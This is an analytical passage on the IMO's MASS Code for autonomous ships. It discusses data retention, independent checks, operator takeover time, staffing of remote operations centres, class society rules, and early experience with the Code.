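Paragraph 9.10 requires enough data to reconstruct the ship's operations, including remote control and the software's decisions. The owner must keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the national authority and accident investigators on request. The rules on voyage data recorders (ships' "black boxes") apply to every autonomous ship.

An earlier draft was more specific about emergencies, with a bracketed provision for the ship and the ROC to automatically store the time of each degraded state or fallback response involving the navigation system. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, proposed deleting the provision because the general rules on data logging already covered it, and it is not in the adopted text. The general rules are probably broad enough to include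 these times, but the draft provision would have ensured that every owner recorded them in a comparable way.

The thirty-day minimum for keeping records is also short. Surveyors review operational records at annual surveys where appropriate, but an owner who kept only the minimum would have deleted about eleven months of them. An ROC planning for its slowest responses will need records of several hundred alarms, which could take years to collect. Response times take up very little storage, so there is no good reason to delete them.

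### Where the Code requires independence

The Code has no single chapter on independent checks. The requirements are spread over several chapters:

| Paragraph | What has to be independent | What a designer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | Mitigation layers, in proportion to the risk | Whether one event could disable several layers |
| 8.4.4 | Fallback states, where the ship needs more than one | Whether they rely on the same thruster |
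| 16.5 | The override and the system it controls | Whether both use the same computer |
| 19.2.2 | The function that supervises the stability system, unless a person does it | Whether the supervisor uses the same tank readings |
| 20.2.4 | The detection and the confirmation of a fire | Whether one burning cable could disable both |

Paragraph 7.9, the most general, covers single failures and foreseeable events that could affect more than one system at a time. The Code addresses common-cause failures through this second category. It does not define "independent", so a team could use the four kinds of connection that RBAT examines to judge independence. A footnote lists EMSA's RBAT among suitable methods, with others such as IEC 61508, but does not recommend it over them.

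The stability provision calls for continuous supervision of the stability system by an "independent/supervising function, or human operator" able to detect failures. The slash leaves it unclear whether a supervising program must also be independent, and nothing requires the human operator to have separate information. If a gauge shows 200 tonnes of water in a ballast tank that is actually empty, an operator who reads the same gauge will not detect the error. A sensor that measures how deep the hull sits in the water would show that the ship is lighter than the gauge implies.

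The fire provision is stricter. If a smoke detector raises the alarm, another device, such as a thermal camera with its own power and cabling, must confirm the fire. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, a second alarm must sound at the control stations and throughout the ship.

The chapter on navigation has no equivalent requirement. Paragraph 16.4.2 requires the navigation system to continuously monitor and analyse all the information it needs for safe navigation, but it does not require a second, independent source for the ship's position or for the objects around it. The general rule on mitigation layers still applies, and a good risk assessment would identify satellite interference. However, the Code specifies independent confirmation for a fire but lets the assessment team decide whether to require it for a position. A false position put the *Royal Majesty* aground, and interference now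 affects thousands of ships. It would be reasonable for the binding version to require an independent position check, with an interval and a threshold that the owner has to justify.

### Ample time, and how many ships

Under paragraph 8.7.4, an operator needs "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. Experiments on takeovers do not establish one figure for how much time is ample. Simulator participants had 20 or 60 seconds, while some captains thought they might need ten minutes.

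An owner could describe either one minute or ten as ample time for the operator, but the choice makes a great difference to the ship's design. Suppose the ship and another vessel are approaching each other at a combined 24 knots, and the ship needs two minutes to get clear. If the operator is allowed one minute, the software has to raise the alarm when the vessels are 1.2 nautical miles apart. Allowing ten minutes increases that distance to 4.8 nautical miles, which may be further than the ship's sensors can reliably identify a small vessel.

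The Code also sets no limit on ships per operator, but leaves that decision to the authorities that approve the crewing. Each ship operated from an ROC needs its own document stating the minimum crew, on board and ashore. An ROC with several ships also needs a master plan for its watches, which every authority that issued one of those documents has to approve. If three ships each require one engineer ashore, the plan shows whether the ROC needs three engineers or one who serves all three.

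Adding a ship later may require a new review. When the authority sets the crew, it must also consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies, not just normal operation. Under paragraph 13.4.3, "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds. If "dedicated" means that they attend to that ship alone, an engineer with three ships needs a colleague who can take over the other two. An authority could test this in a drill by starting an emergency on one ship and a lesser fault on another two minutes later.

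### Always ready, even without a link

Paragraph 8.7.2 requires operators always to be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. On a ship with nobody aboard, this is impossible when the data link fails. Other parts of the Code provide for such failures. Paragraph 17.2.9 allows for a fallback state after a loss of connection, and paragraph 24.2.5 requires machinery that can withstand one. The security rules also require a way to disconnect a remote operations centre that an attacker has compromised, which deliberately stops its operators from taking over.

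The provisions are consistent if "always" means whenever a secure link is working, and if the ship can keep itself safe at all other times. Safety then depends more on the fallback state than on the operator, so an authority should ask how long the ship can safely remain in that state without help. If a tug takes 40 minutes to reach the ship in the strait, an anchor that holds until then would be adequate, but a battery that lasts 20 minutes would not.

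Being always prepared also conflicts somewhat with having ample time, because an operator who needs several minutes to take over is not ready in the usual sense. A sensible compromise is that operators must be able to take over within a stated time, and that the software must warn them at least that long in advance. This is close to the rule for constrained autonomy that Rødseth and Wennersberg proposed.

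In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a commentary for the National University of Singapore, Friedman (2026) doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the Code, because the duty of human oversight seems to contradict the definition of "autonomous".

Friedman was working from a draft, and the objection is weaker against the adopted wording, which defines autonomous equipment as able, "under specified conditions", to determine its actions without human intervention. Equipment can meet this definition while somebody stands by, as an autopilot does. But an owner who must keep a prepared operator for every function still saves little work by making the function autonomous. Bainbridge's argument that people cannot stay prepared by watching a reliable machine also applies.

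Friedman also finds it unclear whether software ashore could operate a ship without a person. The adopted text does not settle this. It defines a "remote operator" as a person, but remote operation requires only that the ship's functions be operated from outside the ship, and an "agent" can be human or software. However, the description of modes has to identify the agent and its location, so an owner could not hide such an arrangement from the authority.

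The commentary's remaining concern is whether the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which treats pollution as something humans cause, would cover pollution that an autonomous ship causes without human intervention. Keeping a person in charge may help, as Friedman acknowledges, but it makes the ship less autonomous.

### The case for goals instead of numbers

The engineers who defend the Code's approach accept that it leaves much undecided. Panos Stavrakakis, who co-chairs an IMarEST group on autonomous ships, argues that prescriptive rules can be a huge barrier to efficiency and safety. Co-chair Liam Talbot writes in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large remotely operated ships, and that the technology changes too fast for rules built around particular solutions.

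There is a good case against setting the same numerical limits for every ship. A limit of three ships per operator would be needlessly strict for ships at anchor and far too generous for ships in the Singapore Strait. If the code set a minimum takeover time of one minute, a designer who could give operators five minutes might give them only one.

The case against making each owner state a maximum response time is much weaker. The Code could require owners to declare the longest response time their design can tolerate and to show in unannounced drills that their operators meet it. The IMO would not have to choose the figure. It already takes this approach to fallback responses, which owners must define in advance and be able to test.

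Talbot thinks the main difficulty is showing that a system meets a requirement. Engineers have to decide which conditions define an autonomous system's limits, how the vessel detects that it is approaching them, and what would prove that its fallback behaviour is safe. These questions are hard to answer for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug among crewed traffic. Talbot warns that the industry could end up with incompatible approaches if every supplier, classification society and authority answers them separately. An operator who moved between two ROCs might then find that "degraded" meant something different on the screens at each.

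### More specific rules from class societies and governments

Classification societies have started to add some of the detail. DNV's labels for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) took effect on 1 January 2025. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* describes four modes of operation: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. The labels also show whether control is on board, off the ship or both. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* adds that the rules contain functional and procedural requirements.

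Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV explain that the lack of detailed guidance had led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and much extra engineering. DNV has a commercial interest in its own solution, but the complaint matches Talbot's.

The AROS categories give more information about a ship than the word "autonomous" does, and a surveyor can use them to work out which requirements apply. But they could mislead an operator, because a ship in DNV's "full autonomy" mode that also followed the Code would still need people prepared to take over. The label therefore belongs in the certificate rather than on the operator's screen, which should show who must act and how soon.

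The American classification society ABS is more cautious about uncrewed ships. Its October 2024 requirements cover autonomous functions and "do not imply unmanned operations" (ABS, 2024). ABS considers fully autonomous, uncrewed ships case by case because they raise further questions about maintenance, incidents and staffing. The distinction is useful because navigation software cannot repair an engine.

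National rules are often more specific about who approves what. National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard issued an instruction in June 2026 for the officials who evaluate uncrewed, autonomous and remotely controlled operations. The instruction gives risk-based guidance to both Coast Guard units and the industry.

Canada has had a policy for small uncrewed vessels since February 2022. PortNews reports that it covers vessels up to 12 metres long or 15 gross tonnage with nobody aboard, and requires their representatives to prepare a risk assessment and apply to a review board before operating. A separate Canadian policy on autonomous navigation systems covers staffing, qualifications and the human element.

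The Code requires remote operators to meet at least the qualification standards in the international convention for seafarers and to have extra training in remote operations, but it sets no hours for that training. The UK's training framework comes closest to setting numerical requirements for operators, with minimum hours of courses and watchkeeping. Inspectors can easily check those hours, but completing them does not prove that an operator can take over a drifting ship in three minutes.

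### The first five months

By early December 2026, most published experience with the Code was about preparing to use it. In June, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency asked for contributions from across the industry (*Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international maritime autonomous surface ships MASS*, 2026) and planned a meeting with companies for the end of that month. Stavrakakis expected progress to be slow because shipowners are conservative about new technology. No ship has been widely reported to hold a full certificate under the Code, although an authority may have issued one quietly.

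The quality of the evidence will depend on what the IMO asks for. In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, an article for the trade association Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) warns that narrow, promotional trials in highly controlled conditions could create false confidence. The reports should include near misses, failed transfers of control, and procedures that did not work. They should also record the mode of operation, the waters, where the master was, and whether responsibility was individual, shared, transferred or unclear.

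Companies have little reason to volunteer such reports, since reporting a failed transfer could delay their next approval or give a competitor an advantage. The IMO could make reporting easier by publishing the results without naming ships or companies. It could also ask for every transfer over a set period, including the successful ones, because readers can't judge ten failures without knowing whether there were 50 attempts or 5,000.

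The Code's approval process creates another bias in early reports. A ship can operate under a provisional certificate while its owner is still testing it, but during those tests it should have extra safeguards, such as a different mode of operation from the one in the final design. In many cases the safeguard will probably be a crew. This is the right way to run a test, but it means many early reports will come from ships on which somebody could walk to the engine room. The reports should therefore record whether people on board helped during each fault, and what would have happened without them.
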